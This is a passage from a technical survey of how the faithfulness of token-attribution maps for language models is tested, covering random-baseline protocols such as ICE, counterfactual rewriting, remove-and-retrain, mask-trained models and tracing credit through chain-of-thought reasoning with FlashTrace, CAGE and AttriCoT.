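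The metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), normalises the scores over the two passages so that they sum to 1. It then subtracts the total score of the story's tokens from the total score of the marked tokens. If a map gives 0.5 to the marked tokens, 0.3 to the rest of the science passage and 0.2 to the story, the DSA is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

| Method | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-70B | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
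|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAGent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |

The DSA cannot exceed 1 when the scores sum to 1, so HETA's DSA of 5.10 is impossible under the published definition. The order of the methods may still be informative, but the sizes of the gaps between them are not.

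Even a correctly scaled DSA would be weak evidence of faithfulness. The science passage always comes second, which favours methods that give more weight to recent text over those that give more weight to early text, such as rollout. Shuffling the passages would remove this problem. The marked tokens also show where the answer appears in the text, but the model may not have needed the text, since a large language model can answer a question about where photosynthesis takes place without it. If the model answered from memory, a faithful map could give the marked tokens little weight.

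The stability test varied the settings that control how a model picks its next token, including temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Across 54 combinations of settings on Llama-3.1-70B, HETA's results on Soft-NC, Soft-NS and DSA changed by at most 0.8%, while those of the competing methods changed by 2.1% to 3.4%. Stability is convenient for users but is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable. The settings also take effect only after the model computes its logits, so for a fixed text and target token, integrated gradients on the logits gives the same map at any temperature. Changes in its results presumably come from differences in the generated text.

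A smaller experiment on the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ addresses the question more directly. Pramanik and colleagues define a faithfulness error that compares the drop in log-probability after masking a set of tokens with the sum of those tokens' scores, much like Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition. The reported faithfulness loss was 0.108 with equal weights, 0.179 with only the masking term and 0.254 with only the curvature term. These results support combining the two terms, but the experiment compares HETA only with variants of itself.

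## Tests against random tokens and natural replacement text

When a removal test reduces a film review to "gorgeous seductive", the model's output may change because important words are missing or because the input is now out-of-distribution. Adjusting for the amount of text removed, as Huang and Chan did, doesn't separate these two causes. Some researchers have tried to separate them by changing the test, and others by changing the model.

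### How unnatural the altered text becomes

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered text is out-of-distribution. They calculated how improbable each of 200 film reviews from SST-2 was under the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2b, and set a threshold that 99% of the reviews fell below. Then they removed or replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had scored highest and counted how many altered reviews exceeded the threshold.

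| Treatment of the highest-scored tokens | Chosen by gradient size | Chosen by leave-one-out | Chosen by Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Hidden from the attention heads | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Rewritten by a fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
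| Rewritten by a fine-tuned GPT-J | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |

Deleting tokens damages the text less than replacing them with mask tokens, but the damage depends heavily on which tokens are deleted. Deleting the tokens selected by Kernel SHAP made the text abnormal four times as often as deleting those selected by gradient size. A deletion test could therefore give Kernel SHAP a better score because its deletions make the text abnormal.

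For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task, no treatment in the table pushed more than 2.3% of reviews over the threshold. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate corrupted input. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, so the fine-tuned model may just have become worse at recognising strange text. Their conclusion is also supported by the rankings of the attribution methods, which were similar under all the treatments for the fine-tuned model but consistent only with the rewritten texts for the instruction-tuned model.

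### The ICE protocol

ICE, the protocol by Basu and Chakraborty, compares each map with chance under two operators, or ways of removing tokens. The first is deletion. The second, retrieval infill, replaces each removed token with one from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away a label.

The test keeps the highest-scored 20% of tokens, $r$, and applies the operator $o$ to the rest. Normalised score retention (NSR) is the share of the original prediction that survives:

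$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction score for the full input, $s(x_o^r)$ is the score after the intervention, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for the same prompt with the review text left out. Subtracting $s(\emptyset)$ removes any bias already present without that text.

For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the model's score for "positive" is 0.78, and for an empty review it is 0.50. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these two words left, the score is 0.72, so

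$$\text{NSR} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

Two words preserve 79% of the signal, but perhaps any two words would. ICE therefore draws 50 random token sets of the same size, applies the same operator to each and calculates their NSR. The win rate is the share of random sets that the map's choice beats. If it beats 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%. The effect size is the distance between the map's NSR and the random average, in standard deviations of the random results:

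$$d = \frac{\text{NSR}_{\text{map}} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

The p-value is the proportion of sets that do at least as well as the map, counting the map itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets with NSR} \ge \text{NSR}_{\text{map}}\}}{50 + 1}$$

When four of the 50 random sets beat the attribution, $p = 5/51 \approx 0.10$. Even a 92% win rate on a single review is therefore weak evidence, so Basu and Chakraborty average over 500 examples per dataset.

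Retrieval infill turns the same review into "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, NSR to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The paper labels this result "weakly faithful", although on its own scale anything above 60% is faithful, 55–60% is weakly faithful, 50–55% is near-random and anything lower is anti-faithful.

Very short texts also bias the win rate downwards. If each word is one token, the five-word review has only ten pairs, so one random draw in ten matches the map's pair, and ICE does not count a tie as a win. The best pair would therefore average a 90% win rate, and a randomly chosen pair would average 45%. With 20 tokens and four kept, there are 4,845 sets, so the bias is negligible.

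The random sets matter because removing almost anything damages the output. In a related experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed written reasoning steps instead of input tokens and compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness, the measure used by the ERASER benchmark. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those only raw comprehensiveness was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%.

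However, comparison with random sets cannot correct for a bad perturbation operator. On SST-2, GPT-2's attention maps had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with replacement by "unknown word" tokens. The random sets went through the same treatment, so the drop suggests that the damage depends on which tokens are chosen.

Retrieval infill preserves the length of the text but not its grammar, producing phrases such as "gorgeous a seductive an". The inserted words can also introduce new evidence. An audit found label-related words in 3.7% of 490 filled-in texts. The win rate differed by 3 points between texts with and without such words, but the difference was not statistically significant.

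### When the two operators disagree

Deletion and infill results differed most for Llama-3.2 on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. Gradient scores hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. The two methods therefore look about equally faithful under deletion, but a researcher who used only infill would recommend the gradient and reject attention as worse than random.

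That gap is an outlier. On the three short-text datasets, attention's win rate was on average 4.6 points higher with deletion than with infill, and the median difference was 1.7 points. Switching between deletion and infill moved 5 of 28 attention results across the 55% threshold for positive evidence.

On IMDB's long reviews, the direction reversed for four of the seven models, and infill was up to 23 points higher. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades the input so much that even well-chosen words can't preserve the prediction, whereas infill at least keeps the review's length.

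The paper sensibly recommends reporting both operators and treating disagreement as uncertainty. It also describes the two results as bounds, but the true value is not guaranteed to lie between them, because both operators discard four-fifths of the original tokens and could err in the same direction. As evidence that agreement is a reliable signal, the paper cites settings where both operators gave high win rates and calls those settings genuinely faithful, which partly assumes the conclusion.

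The wording of the prompt can matter more than the operator. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate under deletion was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 classified 31% to 34% of the pairs correctly with these prompts, which is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Some of ICE's results therefore concern explanations of output from a model that could not do the task.

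All four English datasets involve classification or short inferences. The protocol would need changes for mathematics, because a problem reduced to a fifth of its tokens is usually unsolvable, whichever fifth remains. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether models needed their written reasoning on 50 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 when the test removed individual tokens and 0.80 when it removed whole steps, so the size of the removed unit can also reverse the conclusion.

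### Counting anti-faithful maps

Basu and Chakraborty report anti-faithful results in 18 of 56 English deletion settings, and warn that such maps actively mislead users. Fourteen involve gradients and four involve attention. In four short reviews they examined closely, the gradient method selected words such as "a" rather than adjectives such as "gorgeous". The win rate was 0% with both operators.

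Those four maps are clearly bad, but 18 settings below 50% is fewer than we would expect if every map were random, which would put about half of the settings, or 28, below 50%. Only two of the 18 are below 40%, the cutoff for "strongly anti-faithful" in the paper's figure. These are the gradient maps for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%).

Six of the others lie between 47% and 50%. The paper gives confidence intervals of about ±5 points for two other low win rates. If the other intervals are equally wide, nine of the 18 results would be indistinguishable from 50%. These results support the conclusion that many gradient maps are no better than random on these tasks and a few are much worse.

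### Agreement with human highlights

Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI and found a near-zero correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human highlights. They calculated overlap as the number of tokens that both the map and the human annotators selected, divided by the number that either selected. Across 351 to 493 examples per model and method, all six correlations between this overlap and the win rate were between −0.02 and 0.04.

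A sample of about 400 would usually reveal a correlation of 0.14 or more but could miss a smaller one. GPT-2's results add little because the model was guessing, and guesses need not depend on the words people consider decisive. The results for the other two models support Jacovi and Goldberg's case against judging attribution maps by how well they match the words people highlight.

### Letting a model rewrite the text

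Retrieval infill draws its words at random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model, the editor, write a fluent replacement that should change the prediction. They train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, along with each text's label, until it can restore the originals. The test then has four steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method scored highest.
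2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second-choice label.
3. Check whether the explained model's prediction flips to that label.
4. If it does not, mask another 10% and repeat, up to a limit of 50%.

The table shows the average percentage of tokens that must be masked for each method, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. Lower percentages are better.

| Scores | Fine-tuned Gemma: SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | Instruction-tuned Gemma: SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
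|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Input times gradient | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Simple methods did best on the fine-tuned model's sentiment predictions. For the instruction-tuned model, the advantage over random scores was smaller, and on AG News no method consistently beat random scores across the three editors. Integrated gradients used only five points along its path, which may partly explain its poor results.

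A text that never flips counts as 50%, so an average of 45% means that at least half the texts reached the limit. The limit makes the differences between methods look smaller.

The test also favours methods that mark words where an edit would change the prediction. In "The pictures are lovely", changing "are" to "aren't" reverses the sentiment, although "are" contributed little to the original prediction. Gradient size measures a similar kind of sensitivity, so its success here shows that it finds sensitive words, which may not be the words that produced the prediction.

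Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and note that an editor may exploit the explained model's shortcuts. *LIBERTy*, a later benchmark, generates pairs of texts from an explicit causal model, so researchers know exactly which concept differs between them. Its tasks include disease detection and CV screening, but it tests concept-based explanations, not scores for individual tokens.

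### Retraining the model on the altered text

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) for images in 2019. It removes the highest-scored features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered examples so that they are no longer unusual inputs for it, and measures the new model's accuracy. If the attribution scores identified the important features, accuracy should fall further than after random removal.

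*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists three drawbacks of retraining: it takes a lot of computation, it leaks the correct label, and it produces a different model from the one being explained. Labels can leak because an explanation depends on the label it explains. If the maps for positive and negative reviews leave different patterns of gaps, the new model can learn to predict the label from the gaps. The new model can also switch to redundant evidence. If the original model relied on "great" and did not use "liked", the new model can learn to use "liked", and a perfectly faithful map will appear to have missed something.

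Surprisingly, many popular attribution methods did no better than random under ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this to the signs of the scores. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first leaves those with the most negative scores in place. Suppose a map for a positive review gives "brilliant" a high score and "dreadful" a negative one, and a map for a negative review does the reverse. After removal, positive reviews still contain "dreadful" and negative reviews still contain "brilliant". The retrained model can learn this reversed rule and remain accurate even though the maps were right.

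Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Their fastest version also retrains only the model's final classification layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

On three small image datasets, plain gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, but integrated gradients came first under the new tests. Cai and colleagues treat this result as support for the tests because they expected it on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a reason not to trust such expectations.

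Integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random on SwinT, a transformer-based image classifier. Cai and colleagues offer cancellation as one explanation. For example, in the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the two inputs are always equal on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both gradients are 0 and both features score 0, although changing either input alone would change the output.

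*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) and its later version give further evidence against relying on ROAR rankings. They show that processing a finished map without using the model or the data can improve its score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* attributes the problem to a preference for blurry maps, again on image data. Text has no exact equivalent of blur, but a test whose score can improve when a map gains no information must measure something besides faithfulness.

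### Making gaps familiar to the model

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs before testing the attribution maps. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset, and F-Fidelity tests how the model would behave if it understood perturbed text, whereas ICE tests the model as deployed. This matters because fine-tuning can change which words a model relies on. In experiments with Gemma-2b, the best attribution method on IMDB was gradient size for the fine-tuned version and input times gradient for the instruction-tuned version.

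Developers can also train a model to handle missing tokens before deployment, so that the tested and deployed models are the same. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this by fine-tuning, and Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to pretraining with Steerling-8B. During training, they divide each text into blocks, mask a random share of each block, from 0% to 100%, and have the model reconstruct the missing tokens. Replacing a word with the mask token therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which satisfies their validity condition for faithfulness.

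Steerling's token scores come from integrated gradients with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. This baseline has a learned meaning, unlike the usual vector of zeros. The model was trained only on masks and whole tokens, so Madsen and colleagues are wrong to say that the path from the baseline to the real token runs through states the model was trained on. Only the two ends are such states. The points between them are mixtures, such as a vector that is 40% mask and 60% "gorgeous". Replacing tokens with masks outright would avoid these mixtures.

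A model's familiarity with masked gaps also doesn't guarantee that its token scores predict what masking does, which is the other condition for faithfulness. The paper's four interpretability metrics don't test this, because they concern the model's internal concepts. Steerling's loss of capability appears moderate, with average benchmark performance within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

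### Maps from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar controls. Its example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 IMDB sentences. Some of the untrained model's internal signals correlated with the sentiment labels at the 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on those signals predicted sentiment better than chance.

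This example concerns internal representations, and the paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of comparisons removes the false correlations. For attribution maps, the paper relies on earlier work where heat maps over images still looked sensible after researchers randomised the model's weights. The paper gives reason for caution about token attributions but does not measure how often they fail in this way.

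The proposed control is to run the same attribution method on copies of the network with randomised weights and compare the results with those for the trained network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The comparison does not require retraining, and some versions randomise only one block of the network.

An attribution map of an untrained network can still be accurate. Even random weights define a function, and leave-one-out correctly measures how that function's output changes when tokens are deleted. But a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot be showing anything the model learned. Attention rollout is an obvious candidate for a test that randomizes the weights, because it is biased towards the first token.

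### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Random token sets, as in ICE | 50 extra runs per input and operator; about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one RTX 4090 graphics card | Models that return prediction scores; tested with maps for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Text rewritten by an editor | Fine-tuning the editor on each dataset, then up to five edits per input and attribution method | Classifiers whose two most likely labels are known |
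| ROAR | Maps for the whole dataset and a new training run for each method and share removed | Models small enough to retrain repeatedly |
| Retraining only the final layer | About 1% of the cost of full retraining | Classifiers with accessible weights; tested on images only |
| F-Fidelity | Hours of fine-tuning per dataset | Models with accessible weights, but the verdict applies to the fine-tuned copy |
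| Training with masks | For Steerling-8B, pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens and a further 150 billion in a second stage | Only models trained or fine-tuned this way |
| Randomised weights | Repeating the attribution for about 20 copies, without retraining | Models with accessible weights |

For an existing open-weight model, random token sets and randomised weights are the easiest checks to combine. An attribution map can pass one and fail the other. It might beat random tokens but pick out the same words in an untrained network because those words are rare, or it might change completely after training but still do no better than random tokens.

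## Attribution through written reasoning in mathematics and multi-hop questions

In the classification tests described so far, the label comes straight after the text it depends on. In mathematics and multi-hop questions, a model usually writes reasoning tokens first and bases its answer mostly on them. A method that explains only the answer therefore assigns most of the attribution to these tokens and very little to the question. Several newer methods trace the attribution back through the reasoning tokens to the question.

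### Why the last step gets the credit

Suppose a problem says that Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans. Each can holds 3 balls. The model writes "2 × 3 = 6", then "5 + 6 = 11", then "The answer is 11". It can write the last number just by copying it from the line before. If we delete the sentence about 3 balls per can but keep the working, the model will almost certainly still write 11, so leave-one-out gives that sentence a score near zero.

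That score correctly measures the sentence's direct effect on the answer, with the written reasoning held fixed. Someone who asks which parts of the problem led to 11 wants the total effect, which also includes the sentence's influence on the reasoning. The two effects are the same when a model answers immediately, but they can be almost unrelated after a long chain of reasoning.

Pan and colleagues, who presented FlashTrace at ICML 2026, call this problem information absorption. They tested Qwen-3 8B on variable tracking, a synthetic task from the RULER benchmark in which the model follows a value through assignments scattered across irrelevant text. When they applied AttnLRP to the final answer, the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The recovery rate, here the share of decisive input tokens that ranked in the top 10% of input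 tokens by attribution, was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first.

These figures all come from one example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is. The paper is also unclear about which method produced the recovery rates, since its main text names AttnLRP and its appendix names a perturbation method, a form of leave-one-out.

A random ranking would put about 10% of the decisive tokens in the top 10%, so the ranking after reasoning was no better than chance. Absorption alone can't explain this, because the recovery rate ranks only input tokens, and their order would have stayed the same if the reasoning had absorbed nine-tenths of each one's score. Reasoning must also change which input tokens affect the answer directly. In Roger's problem, for instance, the words "how many" may still directly affect what the model reports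 at the end, while the model has already used the numbers in its reasoning.

### How FlashTrace follows the credit back

FlashTrace builds on IFR's proximity scores. Because IFR explains one target token at a time, tracing a chain of 5,000 reasoning tokens would take 5,000 runs. FlashTrace explains the whole span $S$ at once by adding up the vectors of its tokens:

$$\mathbf{Y}_S = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{y}_i$$

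It then needs the contribution of each context token $j$ to this sum. In one attention head, token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the transformed value vector. Since $\mathbf{v}_j$ depends only on token $j$, it is the same for every target position and can come out of the sum:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

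If three target tokens attend to token $j$ with weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the token's vector is (2, 1), its contribution to the span is 0.6 × (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6). FlashTrace adds the weights first, so it multiplies the vector only once. For a span of 5,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries, this takes about 9,000 operations per context token in each layer instead of about 20 million. FlashTrace then measures the proximity between the summed contribution and $\mathbf{Y}_S$, as IFR does for a single position.

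Adding the vectors first can lose information. If two target tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their sum is (0, 2), so whatever produced the 3 and the −3 gets no credit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it harm their results.

Because of the summing, repeating the attribution for the reasoning itself takes little computation. The invented scores below illustrate this for Roger's problem. Each row divides the credit for one line of the model's output among the parts of the text before it.

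| Line to explain | Roger has 5 balls | He buys 2 cans | Each can holds 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 + 6 = 11 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |

1. In the first hop, FlashTrace explains the final answer. The input gets 0.10 and the reasoning gets 0.90.
2. It builds a new target from the reasoning tokens, giving each one a weight equal to its score from the first hop. Here only "5 + 6 = 11" has any weight.
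3. In the second hop, it explains this new target. The input gets 0.30, and earlier reasoning gets 0.70.
4. It multiplies the second result by the 0.90 that had gone to the reasoning and adds it to the first. The input's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37.

For any number of hops, the final scores of the input tokens are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Big)\mathbf{w}^{(k)}$$

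where $\mathbf{w}^{(k)}$ holds the input scores from one hop and $\rho_j$ is the share that went to the reasoning. The counting starts at 0, so $K = 1$ means two hops in total, which is the setting in all the main experiments.

In Roger's problem, two hops don't reach the two sentences about the cans. The 0.37 goes to "Roger has 5 balls", and the remaining 0.63 stays with "2 × 3 = 6". A third hop would split that 0.63 equally between the sentences about the cans, giving each 0.315. Real scores are more spread out, so the second hop usually starts from many reasoning tokens and can reach more of the input than in this example.

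### How well FlashTrace works

Pan and colleagues used problems that Qwen-3 8B had answered correctly, 100 each from MATH and MorehopQA. MorehopQA adds a further step to multi-hop questions, such as asking for the date one week after a person's birth. RISE and MAS are the deletion scores defined earlier, so lower is better. Context length probing, in the table, scores text by how much the prediction changes when that text is added to the context.

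| Method | MATH RISE | MATH MAS | MorehopQA RISE | MorehopQA MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.446 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| IFR | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out, by sentence | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.249 | 0.347 |
| Context length probing | 0.362 | 0.491 | 0.249 | 0.348 |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.536 | 0.265 | 0.368 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.524 | 0.286 | 0.458 |

FlashTrace ranks first in every column, but on MATH its RISE is only 0.006 lower than IFR's, a difference of less than 2%. With 100 problems and no reported measure of variation, that could easily be chance. The MAS gap is larger (0.044). Since RISE depends only on the order of the tokens, nearly all of this gap must come from the sizes of the scores FlashTrace gives them. On MorehopQA, most of the improvement in MAS comes from a better order.

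All six methods score similarly on MATH, which may be due more to the task than to the methods. Competition problems contain little unnecessary text, so removing almost any part spoils the solution. MorehopQA prompts include whole paragraphs, many of them irrelevant, and a good method can rank the irrelevant ones last.

The evaluation also favours methods that explain the reasoning, because it measures the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. The competing methods explain only the answer. Their scores for reasoning tokens are discarded, and their input scores are scaled up to compensate. FlashTrace explains the answer and then the reasoning, so it covers more of the text that the evaluation measures.

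Tracing through the reasoning seems to contribute almost nothing to FlashTrace's lead. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace scores 0.127 on RISE and 0.209 on MAS without the second hop, compared with 0.128 and 0.205 with it. Two further hops raise the scores to 0.133 and 0.209. These results are inconsistent with the paper's claim that direct attribution performs poorly and that one recursive hop improves it significantly. The advantage over IFR on MorehopQA must therefore come almost entirely from adding up the answer's token vectors before measuring proximity.

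Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with exhaustive tracing, which runs IFR separately for every reasoning token. On MorehopQA, exhaustive tracing scored 0.116 on RISE and 0.193 on MAS, each 0.012 better than FlashTrace. On RISE, that gap is about two-thirds the size of FlashTrace's lead over ordinary IFR. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for exhaustive tracing.

FlashTrace's speed advantage over IFR depends on the length of the target. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and IFR more than 38 minutes, which Pan and colleagues report as a speedup of over 130 times. The advantage is smaller for short answers to long prompts, because there is much less repetition to avoid. On HotpotQA prompts of 4,096 tokens, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7.

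The reported difference is very large on code. Qwen-3 8B wrote a solution to each of the 133 Python exercises in the Aider benchmark. FlashTrace scored 0.013 on RISE and 0.173 on MAS when it explained all the code. IFR scored 0.710 and 0.782 when it explained only the last line, and an average over separately explained tokens was only slightly better, at 0.707 and 0.773. The description of these baselines suggests that they attributed only the final line. Explaining that line is a poor way to find which instructions produced the whole program, so part of this comparison is weak evidence about the methods. If the average covered the whole program, it should have closely resembled FlashTrace, as it did on MorehopQA, and a gap of nearly 0.7 on RISE would be hard to explain.

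On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, FlashTrace scored 0.391 on RISE, compared with 0.435 for IFR and 0.473 for AttnLRP. Its MAS was 0.488, compared with 0.603 for IFR and 0.686 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace's RISE lead over IFR was about seven times as large as on Qwen, but Pan and colleagues again give no measure of variation.

They advise users to treat the maps as a rough guide when many tokens each contribute a little, because key evidence can then fall outside the top-ranked tokens. The maps can also give too much credit to formatting and connecting words. Both warnings apply to mathematics, where a condition may be spread over several symbols and the text is full of repeated notation.

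### Following every path between sentences

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) avoid the limit on hops by following every path back to the prompt. Their framework, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can explain a single piece of output. It usually treats sentences as the units to save computation.

CAGE first explains each generated sentence in terms of all the sentences before it, including the model's own. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each generated sentence has exactly one unit of credit to pass back. These shares are the edges of a graph. If $A$ is the matrix that contains them, the total influence along all paths is

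$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The term $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. To explain an answer of several sentences, CAGE adds up their rows and keeps the scores for the prompt.

The table for Roger's problem represents such a graph. CAGE gives 0.37 to "Roger has 5 balls" and 0.315 to each of the other two sentences, so the prompt's scores sum to 1. Direct attribution would have given all the prompt's credit to "Roger has 5 balls".

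Dropping negative scores makes this calculation stable, but it means CAGE can't show that a sentence counted against an answer. The fixed unit of credit is also a strong assumption. Suppose the prompt and the working contain the same facts, so the answer barely depends on any one sentence. If removing the last step lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.02 and removing a prompt sentence lowers it by 0.01, CAGE turns these tiny effects into shares of 67% and 33%.

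Walker and Ewetz tested the framework with five base methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models. Their Math dataset combines school problems from two collections, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. Attribution coverage is the proportion of real sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table shows the change when CAGE replaces direct attribution. Higher coverage and lower RISE are better.

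| Model | Coverage with leave-one-out | RISE with leave-one-out | RISE with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.289 → 0.213 | 0.257 → 0.229 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.285 → 0.221 | 0.429 → 0.412 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.238 → 0.184 | 0.310 → 0.297 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.230 → 0.425 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.204 → 0.196 |

Coverage improved in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by 40% on average. The average gain was about 87% for leave-one-out and ReAGent, and about 9% for the other three methods. Coverage is a lenient measure for CAGE because combining the maps of several sentences tends to even out the scores, and coverage rewards even scores whether or not the model relied equally on every sentence.

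The deletion tests are better evidence because they don't require equal shares. CAGE had lower RISE and MAS than direct attribution in every comparison across the Math data, MorehopQA and a task where the model had to list some of the facts in its prompt. With leave-one-out on MorehopQA, RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.307 for Llama 3 8B. Some other improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184.

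CAGE therefore gains from tracing on the same benchmark where FlashTrace gained nothing, probably because their base methods differ. When the written reasoning is in the context, leave-one-out's direct scores for the prompt are often close to noise, so most of the information comes from the indirect paths. IFR, by contrast, can credit a prompt token even if the model could have done without it.

### Attributing to the steps of the chain

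A user may care less about the prompt than about which step of a solution led to a later one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method designed for this purpose. It splits the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, usually sentences or steps, and scores each unit's influence on every later one.

AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. Each run gives results for all later units, so a question of 5 sentences with 40 steps takes 45 runs plus one for the original text. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier unit adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of the unit being explained.

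In the default version, the linear model has just enough data to fit every removal exactly, so without the optional penalty its weights are ordinary leave-one-out scores. A larger version, AttriCoT-2x, also removes random pairs of units, so the linear model is fitted to more runs than it has weights. This doubled the number of runs but usually improved the results by less than 1%.

The most similar competing method is the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, whose title refers to the few pivotal sentences that determine where a chain of reasoning goes. *Thought Anchors* works with sentences because there are 10 to 30 times fewer of them than tokens, and each often states a single proposition. Like AttriCoT, its masking method removes one sentence at a time, but it measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes, while AttriCoT uses only the probability of the text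 the model wrote.

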